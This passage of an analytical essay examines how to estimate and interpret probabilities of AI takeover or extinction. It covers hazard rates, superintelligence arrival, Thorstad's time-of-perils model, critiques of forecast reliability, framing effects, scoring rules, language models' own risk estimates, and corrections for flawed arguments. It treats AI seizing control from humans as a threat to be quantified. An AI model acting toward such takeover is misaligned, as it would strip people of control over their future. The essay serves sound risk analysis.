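Both rates peak between 2031 and 2050, though the panel's hardly changes. AIRO's rate rises about fourteenfold after the first year. Someone who took its one-year forecast as the normal yearly risk would put the total risk by the end of 2030 at about 0.04%, less than a tenth of AIRO's own forecast. That is a serious error for anyone deciding whether to start a safety programme that takes four years to produce results.

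These rates are rough. Each of AIRO's figures is a median of four forecasts, and the models in the middle may change from one date to the next, so perhaps no single model's forecasts follow this exact pattern. The fall after 2050 also doesn't prove that the models forecast a safer world, since uncertainty about the rate itself can produce a similar fall.

It is harder to tell whether Christiano expects the yearly rate to rise. Wells reports that after giving his three-year warning in Toronto, Christiano added that "much of the risk is further out". That suggests a rising rate, but even at a constant 21% a year, 29 of the 50 percentage points would fall after the first year. His rate rises only if his one-year figure for full-speed development is below about 21%, and he gave that figure as "significantly more than" 10%.

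### Arrival and outcome

A constant rate suits accidents that could happen on any day, such as house fires. It suits AI takeover less well if takeover requires a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. In that case the probability for a window is a product of two others:

P(takeover in the window) = P(the dangerous capability arrives in the window) × P(takeover before the window closes, given that it arrives)

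Christiano told Patel that he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three. If takeover required superintelligence, and the total risk of takeover for the year were 10%, the chance of takeover given superintelligence would be 0.10 ÷ (1/3), or 30%.

That 30% is only an illustration, because the one-in-three estimate assumes that development does not slow and the 10% estimate makes no such assumption. If the chance of superintelligence were one in four after allowing for slowdowns, the second factor would be 40%. That factor would be lower if weaker AI systems could also take over. According to Patel, Christiano also gives no current method for controlling superintelligence more than a 50% chance of working on its own. This is compatible with 30%, since developers can combine methods and some takeovers would happen after the year ended.

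Splitting the risk makes a big difference over longer windows. Suppose superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving each year until it does, that its arrival leads quickly to takeover 30% of the time, and that the danger ends if humans keep control. The risk is then 10% over one year, as before, 21% over three years, and just under 30% over ten, and it never exceeds 30%. With a constant risk of 10% a year, it would reach 65% in ten years and keep climbing towards 100%. So two people who agree on a 10% risk for next year can differ by more than a factor of two on the risk over the decade.

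The ceiling also limits which estimates are consistent with each other. A 50% chance of takeover within three years requires the chance of takeover given arrival to be at least 50%, even if arrival is certain. If Christiano believes takeover requires superintelligence, he must think the risk of takeover in a full-speed transition is considerably higher than 30%.

Disagreements about when advanced AI will arrive matter most in short windows. Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. If both put the chance of takeover given arrival at 30% (a figure assumed for illustration), their totals for that window would be about 6% and above 15%. But Erdil does expect very capable AI eventually. Patel reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so extending the window to 2060 would probably close much of the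 gap. A longer window would not reduce a disagreement about what happens after arrival.

Views about arrival can also change quickly. In 2023 Christiano gave advanced AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040, according to the summary of an earlier interview with Patel. The 2030 figure averages a little over 2% a year. The two interviews may not have used the same definition of advanced AI. But a change from about 2% a year to one in three would multiply the near-term risk many times, even if his view of the outcome had stayed the same.

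### Risk delayed and risk removed

A fixed window can make a delay look much better than it is. Suppose there is a 5% risk of takeover, all of it between 2027 and 2029, because that is when companies would build the dangerous system. If governments agree to a three-year delay, the risk for 2027–2029 falls to zero. But if the companies then build the same system in the same way between 2030 and 2032, the risk over all six years is still 5%.

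If the takeover would have killed everyone, the delay still gives each person three more years of life in 5% of cases, or about eight weeks on average. It does more than that only if people use the time to lower the risk. If three years of safety research would reduce the risk from 5% to 2%, an expected-value calculation should count a reduction of three percentage points, not the five that disappear from the first window.

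Short windows can also make precautions look less valuable than they are. A research programme that needs five years to produce anything counts as worthless over a three-year window, even if it would later remove most of the danger.

People who call for a slowdown usually say what the time is for. Turner wants companies to slow their largest training runs so that researchers have longer to work on safety, according to EconoTimes. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which Constantin reports would take at least months and possibly six to twelve. Christiano worries that if companies slowed down later with their present security, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. Such a delay could raise the total risk by passing the dangerous work to someone less careful. Estimating the value of a delay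 therefore requires forecasting what everyone, including rivals, will do during it.

### The time of perils

The value of surviving a window depends on the risk that remains after it closes. At a constant rate λ, the average wait for the catastrophe is 1/λ, or about nine and a half years if the risk is 10% a year. Getting safely through this year would then give people less than ten more years on average. If the risk instead fell to almost nothing next year, surviving this year would give them the rest of their natural lives. This difference matters even to someone who cares only about people now alive, and far more to someone who also counts future generations.

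The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilization enters a "time of perils" when it gains the power to destroy itself. Some civilizations learn to limit their use of that power and reach safety, while others perish. The time-of-perils hypothesis holds that humanity is in such a period now, and that the risk is high but will fall to a low level if we survive.

The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that the case for giving overwhelming priority to existential risk depends on this hypothesis. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's potential. Thorstad starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r, and the only catastrophe is extinction. The expected value of the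 future is then

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose that someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, leaving later centuries alone. This raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, the value of this century plus everything expected after it. Multiplying the two gives

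f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk r cancels out. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing it entirely is worth only one century. A higher risk means more danger to remove but less future to save, and in this model the two effects balance exactly.

If future people count and the risk keeps recurring, cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less to someone who thinks the risk is high. Thorstad's model makes such a cut a hundred times more valuable at a risk of 0.2% than at 20%. In Timothy Gowers's calculation, which counts only people now alive, the starting level of risk makes no difference.

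Thorstad tries several changes to the model. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is still worth only 4.5 times the present century. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century at once is worth just five ninths of a century. The change that makes a large difference is to let the risk fall. If r lasts for N centuries and then drops to a lower level, reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

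f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V_safe

where V_safe is the value of the future once the perils are over. The second term does nearly all the work when V_safe is large. The next table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in a risk of 20% per century.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
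| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The value of the same cut in risk ranges from a tenth of a century to 160 centuries across the table. It is high only if the dangerous period is short and the world afterwards is very safe.

Thorstad doubts that this will happen. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks they give little detail about how this would reduce the risk. He thinks the best argument is probably an economic one from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk dwindles. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that pessimists fear most come from new technology. Safety research can itself create dangerous technology, since a device that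 deflects asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, although each country would prefer that others pay.

Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord estimates all natural risks at one in 10,000 over the next century, out of a total risk of one in six, so Thorstad expects settlement to help little. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) criticizes that part of Thorstad's argument, but also suspects that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer".

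In an online discussion of the paper, also titled *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one commenter thought it absurd that the risk should stay constant as humanity grows, because a larger and richer civilization should be harder to destroy and would spend more to protect itself. Even a constant risk of 0.01% per century makes survival for ten billion years practically impossible. The commenter also thought that a future century could be worth over a billion times as much as this one. Thorstad answered that a falling risk needs a mechanism, and that the speed of the fall matters. For example, if a 20% risk halves every century, humanity has about a 65% chance of never going extinct. If the risk stays at 20%, humanity has only an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries.

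Another commenter argued that a temporary danger is no stranger than a permanent one. The risk to humanity must have been low for most of history, or we wouldn't be here, so anyone who thinks it is high now already accepts that it changes. People who survive a shooting or an infection usually return to normal risk, and hardly anyone repeatedly faces a one in four chance of death for long. A critic replied that the risk might oscillate or drift, in which case a high level could well last. The commenter conceded that this was a large omission, and that such general considerations might justify being 90% to 99.9% confident that we are not in a short time of perils, but not much more.

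The answer depends heavily on how small that remaining credence is. Suppose someone gives a credence c to the most favourable case in Thorstad's table, worth 160v, and otherwise expects a constant risk, which makes the same cut worth 0.1v. At c = 10% the expected value is about 16v, and at c = 0.1% it is about 0.26v. In a later online exchange, Thorstad considers a credence of one in 100,000 and notes that it lowers the value of reducing the risk by five orders of magnitude. In the example above, the time of perils would then add almost nothing to the 0.1v expected under constant risk.

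Thorstad's paper sets aside the possibility that advanced AI itself ends the perils, for example by putting civilization under a single body able to manage every other risk. That case is the most relevant to near-term AI risk. If the danger lasts for one period (N = 1), the second term of the formula becomes f × r × V_safe, which is proportional to r. A pessimist about the present then has more reason than an optimist to cut the risk by a given fraction, whereas in the constant-risk model such a cut is worth the same to both. The one-period case fits someone who expects humanity either to lose control when superintelligence first arrives or to be safe from then on. Thorstad's conclusion applies to someone who expects every new generation of AI to bring a new danger of the same size, because the perilous period is then long.

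## How far can a stated probability be trusted?

An annual rate is only as reliable as the estimate it comes from. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on these estimates, though they don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise or to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions. In their view, a government restricting people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of powerful AI models, has to justify the restriction to the people affected, and it can't do that with a probability nobody can explain.

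### What could back up a number

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident by counting accidents in a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as drivers in the same city. A different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder in politics. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

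Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI has no usable reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's estimates from historical analogies partly support this view, because the average odds of extinction varied by a factor of more than 100 depending on the method used to combine the classes.

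A tested theory can support a probability for an event that nobody has observed. No one has seen an asteroid big enough to end civilization hit the Earth, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to calculate how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide. AI has no equivalent theory. The nearest thing Narayanan and Kapoor found is a set of estimates of how much computing power human-level AI would need. These estimates rely on shaky comparisons with the brain and don't address whether people could control such an AI.

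Without cases or theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and they disagree widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to see on the published graph. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

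### Whether to do without numbers

Describing a probability in words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. In their written report, they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable, according to the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman.

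Friedman and other researchers found that rounding forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament into broad categories made them less accurate. Forecasters on ordinary political questions evidently know more than a word like "unlikely" can convey. This doesn't show that the digits in an extinction forecast are informative, because the tournament's questions had answers that someone could check.

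Numbers can also expose an inconsistency that words would hide. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that blacks out the United States for a day. The sceptic adds that such an attack would raise the estimate to one in 1,000. These three figures can't all be right, because the blackout route alone contributes

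0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated total. Someone who had only called the catastrophe "very unlikely" would never have noticed the problem.

People interpret stated probabilities very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. They think experts are turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

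Another defence of rough estimates is that some decisions can't wait for better ones. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings. It argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that people have to work with them whenever doing nothing is one of the options. This is a good point, though the *Challenger* engineers had at least seen damaged seals from earlier flights.

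Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know what restrictions would do if forecasts are so unreliable, and whether good policies should also help if the risk is high. The essay's answer is that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom. Someone who thinks AI companies are imposing a danger on people who never agreed to it would put the burden on the companies, and better statistics would not settle that disagreement.

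The economist Harford (2026) renewed the criticism in *The problem with P(doom)*, after Evan Hubinger's post. Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions was to define the outcome, set a deadline and wait, but this is little use when the outcome is the death of all humans. Harford agrees that people should discuss how to stop AI from killing everyone, but doubts that exchanging p(doom) figures is a good way to start.

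Harford also describes a mainframe maker's careful forecast of world demand for computing power, which would have been useless even if correct. The company had not considered what form that power would take, so it was unprepared for laptops and games consoles. Similarly, even if a 10% probability of AI catastrophe were correct, people would not know from it which failure to prepare for. Harford sees an advantage in AIRO's questions about smaller losses of money or life, because people can observe those losses and perhaps learn something about the larger risks.

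### Percentages and odds

The way a question is asked can change the answer by several orders of magnitude. The organizers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the median respondent put human extinction by 2100 at 5% and extinction caused by AI at 2%. In a follow-up, the organizers asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X", after showing them ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answers fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

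The first figure is 750,000 times smaller than the percentage answer, and the second is 600,000 times smaller. People who answer in percentages may be reluctant to go far below 1%, while the lightning example encourages very large values of X. The organizers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so their survey can't show which mattered more.

The lower answers are not necessarily the accurate ones. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact, or about 1 in 13 million between 2022 and 2100. If such an impact would kill everyone, asteroids alone would account for all of the public's 1 in 15 million, leaving nothing for nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI. Most respondents probably had no settled estimate before the survey and were guided by the question.

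The organizers did not give the odds version to the AI experts or superforecasters, so nobody knows how much it would have changed their answers. The effect would probably have been smaller for them, since superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and many of the experts already had a view. But even a much smaller effect would matter. A hundredfold reduction, for example, would lower the experts' median for AI-caused extinction from 3% to 0.03%.

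### How many forecasts it takes to find an error

Forecasters don't have long records on rare disasters, so we can't simply trust those with the best scores. Two commonly used scores also work badly for rare events, though they work well for elections. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened.

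When forecast probabilities are small, the ranking of forecasts can depend on a handful of events. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) compare a forecast of 1 in 1,000, about the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck, with a forecast of 1 in 3,000. On the logarithmic score, the lower forecast scores about 0.00067 higher than the other each time there is no earthquake, and the higher forecast scores about 1.1 higher each time there is one. A single earthquake therefore outweighs about 1,650 observations without one.

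On average, 10,000 observations would include 10 earthquakes if the higher forecast is right and about three if the lower one is. Chance variation often makes it hard to tell which forecast is better. Serafini and colleagues preferred one forecast only when a confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. The table gives the probability that they could not choose between the forecasts after 10,000 observations.

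| True probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 79% | 70% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 85% | 85% |

Extending the same test to larger samples suggests that telling the two forecasts apart four times out of five would take roughly 50,000 to 60,000 observations. Someone who answered 100 such questions a year would need a century to reach even 10,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event, but G never gives a figure below 1%. G would therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk of disaster by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score. The numbers are so large because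 G's habit affects only one forecast in 100 and worsens G's score only slightly each time. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a tendency to overestimate rare risks.

This conclusion is too strong, because F and G answer different questions in the example, and most of the difference between their scores comes from luck. If they answered the same questions, the luck would cancel out wherever their forecasts agreed. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either score, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. But the number rises quickly for smaller probabilities, and detecting a forecaster who never goes below 1 in 10,000 would take about 100,000 questions on events rarer than that.

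Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so guessing high is safer. The Brier score has no such penalty, and Serafini and colleagues show that, on average, it ranks a forecast of zero above any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecaster who says zero will tend to score better than one who says 0.3%.

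Neither rule works for a forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to apply it. The 2022 tournament instead rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that participants in future tournaments will start from the published medians and adjust them only slightly, which could make forecasts converge without new evidence.

### Records on other questions

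Forecasters do have track records on AI progress, and some of the 2022 tournament's forecasts were badly wrong. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

That is a reason to distrust low estimates of near-term risk that assume slow progress. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the disagreement, because sceptics and worried experts also differ on what very capable AI would do. Someone who underestimates AI's ability at mathematics can still be right that it won't kill a tenth of humanity.

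More of the tournament's questions will have answers by 2030. One is how many international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths will occur by then, and both groups predicted about two. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, these questions will help show whether the people who forecast best over five to eight years also hold different views about long-run risks to humanity.

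AI forecasters matched superforecasters on ordinary questions in 2026, which makes AIRO's forecasts more credible than they would have been a year or two earlier. But skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to questions about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Hardly anyone would believe it, because predicting elections is so different from predicting alien landings.

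Narayanan and Kapoor trust forecasts of AI milestones more, such as test scores or effects on jobs, because these are neither unique nor very rare. But it is hard to choose a meaningful milestone. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the definition was based on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

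### Why 241 language models agree

Language models give much more similar estimates of AI risk than people do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk reports asking 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question came word for word from a survey of AI researchers and set no deadline. Each model answered five times, without web access.

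| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

If the models' errors were independent, the average of 241 answers with this little spread would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points. That accuracy isn't believable, because the models learned from much the same writing, which probably included published polls of experts, and their developers then used similar methods to shape how they express opinions. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models' average answer plausibly reflects an average of what humans have written. Asking more models therefore adds little evidence.

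Newer models agree even more closely than older ones. Their answers had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for models released before 5 March 2026. Models could be getting better at judging the risk, but the closer agreement could also come from greater overlap in their training data.

Models that cost more to use, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. This pattern is harder to explain as an echo of human opinion. More capable models may be better at assessing the danger, or they may have learned more from what worried people write. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates would persist if developers kept published figures out of the training data.

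Agreement among AIRO's four models is also weak evidence that they are right, since the models came from only two companies.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a careful calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord and colleagues show that this matters most when the answer is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

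P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report concludes that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it did. The formula gives

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that comes from the chance of a flaw, and the original one in a billion hardly matters.

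A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. A study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract 1 to 10 of every 1,000 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high and the science is good. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The explosion was 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

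Particle colliders are the best-known case for the formula. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. An influential safety analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, based on the fact that natural cosmic rays have long produced similar collisions without destroying the stars. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

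Five years after the collider started running, two researchers found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. People can only observe a universe in which their own planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The experts who approved the collider had missed this flaw, but correcting it revealed no danger, since the new estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original.

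The next debate was about whether the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva could create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Its safety analysis, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, used three arguments. Black holes as small as the collider could make should evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones without harm. If they lost their charge too, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this approach because all three arguments would have to fail before there was any danger.

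They still wanted further analysis. Losing the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster had to be below

1,000 ÷ 6,500,000,000 ≈ 0.00000015

Suppose the whole safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, which Ord and colleagues regard as generous. The overall probability of disaster would then depend on how likely disaster would be if the case were flawed.

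| P(disaster given a flaw) | Overall probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 6,500 |
| 0.15% | About 1 in 7 million | About 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.65 |

Ord and colleagues thought it overconfident to assume a figure below 0.15% without an argument. But nobody knew the right figure, and a critic could reasonably answer that a flaw in a proof of safety seldom means there is any danger. The table shows that the result depends almost entirely on this guess.

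According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano told a conference that the probability of disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument for that figure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the overall probability can be that low only if the probability of disaster given a flaw is around 10⁻³⁶ or less. No one could justify so low a probability for a case in which the physics is wrong.

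The physicist Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalls that in 2000, when he criticized the earlier risk assessments, many colleagues resisted even the idea of multiplying the probability by the stakes. An upper limit of 2 in 100,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth allows for about 100,000 expected deaths, though the true figure could be zero.

Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, takes the opposite view. He calls it a fallacy to oppose colliders because something unforeseen might happen, and says that only probabilities from sound principles and observed frequencies are reliable guides to action. Otherwise, he argues, someone could invent a theory that poetry drives people to murder, give it a non-zero probability and demand a ban on poets. Ord and colleagues consider a similar case, in which somebody worries that dropping a pencil could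 end the world. Since there is no plausible way for this to happen, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

That reply works for pencils and probably for poets, but not for colliders, because physicists had described specific ways a disaster might happen and thought them worth investigating. Crease's rule is also too broad. There is no record of past LHC disasters from which to calculate a probability, so the rule would exclude low estimates too.

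With AI, the chance that an argument is flawed must be far higher than 1 in 1,000, since none of the arguments has a tested theory behind it. Suppose a sceptic's argument gives a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, has a 10% chance of being wrong, and would leave a 1% risk if it were. The total is

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 0.11%

which is eleven times the original figure. Now suppose a worried person's argument gives 50%, has a 30% chance of being wrong, and would leave a 5% risk if it were. The total is 36.5%. In these examples, doubt raises the low estimate elevenfold and lowers the high one by about a quarter.

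Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for errors in their own models. They see this need as further proof that the forecasts are guesses, because no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong. Ord and colleagues would agree that the extra terms for model error are hard to estimate, but they think crude guesses are enough to show that some tiny probabilities are not credible.

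The correction applies only to a probability derived from a particular argument. Someone who says "0.01%" after allowing for the ways they might be mistaken should not adjust the figure again. Published estimates, including AIRO's, rarely make clear whether the forecaster has made that allowance.

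## What does a single number leave out?

A forecaster who says "5%" might be sure that the chance is 5%, or might think it is either 1% or 9% without knowing which. For some decisions the difference doesn't matter. Suppose an action is worth a + bp if the chance of catastrophe is p, where a is its value if all goes well and b is the (negative) change if catastrophe strikes. Someone unsure of p gives credences w₁, w₂ and so on, adding up to 1, to the possible values p₁, p₂ and so on. The expected value is

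w₁(a + bp₁) + w₂(a + bp₂) + …

= a + b(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

The sum in the last bracket is the average of the possible probabilities. How far apart they are makes no difference.

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, reached this conclusion while analysing failures at nuclear power plants. He imagines an unknown "definitive number" that people would adopt as their probability if they learned it. If they have to decide about a single event without learning more, then to be consistent they must use the mean of the number's possible values, not the median. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a project carries no risk of disaster, and otherwise thinks the risk is 50%. The median is zero and the mean is 5%, so using the median would mean taking no precautions against a 5% chance of disaster. *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) gives the same rule, but warns that combining the possible probabilities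 into one may lose information.

The information a single number leaves out doesn't matter if there is only one event, nobody can learn anything before choosing, the forecast doesn't depend on how people respond, and people agree on how to weight the possible probabilities. Decisions about AI often fail to meet all four conditions.

### The same risk this year, a different risk this decade

Ana and Ben both put the chance of catastrophe in the next year at 9.1%. Ana is certain the chance is 9.1% in every year humanity reaches. Ben thinks the hazard rate is equally likely to be 20% a year or zero. A hazard rate of 20% gives an 18.1% chance of catastrophe within a year, and half of that is 9.1%.

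| | Ana: known rate | Ben: 20% a year or none |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over 1 year | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Risk over 3 years | 25% | 23% |
| Risk over 10 years | 61% | 43% |
| Risk over 20 years | 85% | 49% |
| Risk in year 2, after a safe first year | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| Risk in year 11, after ten safe years | 9.1% | 2.2% |

Ben's total can never pass 50%, because he thinks there is a 50% chance that there is no danger at all. A safe year also lowers his credence in the dangerous rate from 50% to 45%, since a safe year is certain if the rate is zero but has an 82% chance if the rate is 20%. After ten safe years, his credence is 12%. A safe year doesn't change Ana's estimate, because she already knows the rate.

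The same thing happens in a population whose members face different risks of death. People at high risk tend to die first, so the death rate among the survivors falls even if nobody's risk has changed. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) credits this result to Vaupel and Yashin (1985). The same arithmetic applies to Ben's case, although there is only one humanity and the mix of risks exists only in his beliefs.

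A year without an AI catastrophe is informative only if the danger was present. If takeover requires superintelligence and nobody has built it, a year without a takeover is little evidence about what would happen once someone does. If the catastrophe is extinction, survival may also be weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason as in the collider debate.

A wider spread of possible rates makes a bigger difference. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result by Sozou about animals that store food and may lose it to thieves. If the hazard rate is uncertain in one particular way, with low rates most likely and an average of k, the chance of keeping the food for t years is 1/(1 + kt). With an average rate of 10% a year, the food has a 9% chance of lasting a century, compared with about 1 in 22,000 if the rate were known to be 10%.

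Over long periods, most of the chance of surviving comes from the lowest risk rates that might be true. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, drew the equivalent conclusion about interest rates. In Thorstad's constant-risk model, this effect can greatly change the value of the future. If the risk per century is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%, the future is worth either four centuries or 999, for an average of about 500. Using the average risk of about 10% gives only nine. Halving this century's risk is still worth just half a century, though, because that result holds at both rates.

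Uncertainty about a shared cause also matters when several similar systems run at once. Suppose companies release ten AI systems, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the risk of at least one catastrophe is about 40%. If the 5% is instead the chance that all ten share a fatal flaw, that risk is 5%.

Howard found that when one nuclear plant in a group fails, people may have to raise their estimate of the risk at the others considerably. Suppose a design has a 90% chance of being good, in which case each plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and a 10% chance of being bad, in which case each has a 1 in 100 chance. Before any failure, the risk for each plant is about 1 in 900. After one failure, the design is probably bad, and the risk for each of the others is about 1 in 110. A serious incident with one AI system should similarly raise concern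 about others trained in the same way. The size of the increase depends on how much of the original uncertainty the systems shared.

### What a test is worth

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, stopping a project would cause a loss of 10, and the project has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. Continuing has an expected loss of 50, so stopping is better. But before deciding, the developers could run a perfect test of whether continuing would lead to catastrophe.

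The value of the test depends on what the 5% means. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that the course is sure to be fatal, and otherwise it is safe, the developers need to stop only if the test finds that it is fatal. Their expected cost is then

0.05 × 10 = 0.5

The test saves 9.5 units compared with stopping at once. If instead the chance of disaster is 5% under every possible version of the facts, as when a disaster depends on accidents that nobody can foresee, the test can't reveal anything. The developers then stop anyway, so the test saves nothing.

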